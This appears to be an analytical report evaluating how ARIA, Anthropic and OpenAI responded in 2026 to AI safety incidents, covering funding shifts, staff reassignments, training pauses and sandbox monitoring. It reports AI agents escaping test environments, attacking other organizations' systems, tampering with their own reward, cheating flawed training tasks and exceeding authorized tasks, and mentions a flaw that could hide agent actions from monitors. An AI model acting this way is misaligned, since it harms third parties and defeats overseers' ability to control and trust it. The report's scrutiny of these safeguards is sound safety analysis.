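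ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to a general chat service, a demonstration that is worth less if companies already sell the riskier product. But "falsified" is too strong, because companies can still restrict dangerous uses, though they do it with filters and vetting instead of proofs. OpenAI, for example, initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

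### What ARIA funds now

The £18 million went to the proof tools. Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for people, and she wants a system in which many AI agents can work in parallel on very large models and proofs. The system should describe software, physical processes, chance and neural networks together. Other teams are working on ways for people to inspect specifications and assumptions, where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed once machines write the proofs.

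Cybersecurity is the first application. Dalrymple had argued that ARIA needed results sooner and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. His argument applies the principle of preferring work that produces results in time. ARIA now takes applications on a rolling basis from teams that want to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

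The red team should provide the clearest early evidence about whether ARIA chose well. That evidence would be more informative if the same attackers spent the same time on similar software without proofs. If they broke into both equally often, the proofs would be adding little.

The new tools might also be unnecessary. Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, which already existed, and models may keep improving with the tools they have. ARIA would then have paid for progress that would have happened anyway, the mistake it tried to avoid by cancelling the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's free tools as training material, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. That would suggest success, although those companies can afford to make their own training material. Ammann expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends, so a full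 assessment will take years.

ARIA mainly gave up independence. A non-profit laboratory under public-interest governance could have been a fallback if commercial models became unsuitable. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she leaves open whether to assume they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof kernel would catch false steps in a deceptive model's proof, but not anything the model left out of the specification.

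ARIA's teams also face a more immediate difficulty. They will be using AI for defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work of this kind.

### Anthropic moves engineers to security

Most of what outsiders know about the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, and they decide what to disclose.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this alongside the company's response to the July incidents, but Fortune (2026) notes that the moves started in April, before Anthropic knew about the incidents. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

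Anthropic was securing the prerequisites first, with people who were fairly easy to reassign. An engineer who builds online services can learn to secure them much sooner than to write formal proofs. The engineers and researchers reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the move took about 38 engineer-years, not counting the value of the delayed features.

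Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Hardening its own computers could not have prevented the July incidents, which happened in another firm's test environment. The incidents show that Anthropic had left a gap that would have taken far less work to close, but they don't show that the move was a mistake.

A better test would compare outside security assessments from before and after the move. The assessments reported in December still placed Anthropic at or below level 3. That is disappointing after such an effort, but without a comparable rating from March, it is hard to say how much the engineers achieved.

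### Repairing the training tasks

Reinforcement learning uses many practice tasks, called training environments, that score a model's work automatically. If a task is flawed, the model may get a high score by cheating, and the habit can carry over to other work, so one flawed task could cause many later failures.

Anthropic had been struggling to check its tasks as fast as it produced them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken instructions and misconfiguration. After the July incidents it paused training in the higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to block escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review.

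To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, but the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the repairs, since Anthropic picked those 80 tasks for their flaws. Training one copy of a model on the task set from before the repairs and another on the repaired set would give a fairer estimate.

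The repairs may require more staff time to work. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic made a larger concession in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing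 human control?*

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic will lose less than that because it is continuing its smaller experiments.

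Investors didn't seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay will ruin a company.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of the broader strategy. Amodei hopes that by staying among the leaders and behaving responsibly, Anthropic will push its competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, the delay improves the plan, but the plan still makes things worse overall.

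The delay will be easier to judge in January. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but it will be judging its own work. It has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, who could report what standard it set and whether it met that standard before training began. If training starts with security and alignment much as they were in November, the six-week delay will have achieved little.

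### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first two, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the restart of the largest run. The third pause followed another escape in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | What it did first |
|---|---|---|
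| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks | Hardened its research environments and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Set stricter safety and security requirements and ran smaller trials |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October, after 11 days | Had AI agents attack its defences, fixed what they found and barred internet access |

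OpenAI was also securing the prerequisites first, and it combined isolation, training and monitoring, whose failures should have different causes. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, so the pause did less harm to safety work.

The August measures were not enough. About three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, then paused again. During this pause, teams of AI agents tested its research environments by trying to break out, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these flaws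 and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI had also red-teamed its environments in August, so another clean result would not mean that no flaws remain.

Outside evidence is less reassuring. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

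Training has had mixed results. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials, while the newer Astra model never did. But its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, tended to go beyond its authorized task, and OpenAI delayed its release to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Good behaviour in one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will behave well. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests.

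OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, though it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Whether the pauses were worthwhile depends largely on how quickly OpenAI catches the next escape. Under the August rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem, and must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30. In July, agents had internet access for twelve days before OpenAI connected them with the attack. The new monitoring will have proved its value if OpenAI stops the next attempt within the hour, and will have failed if the victim notices first.
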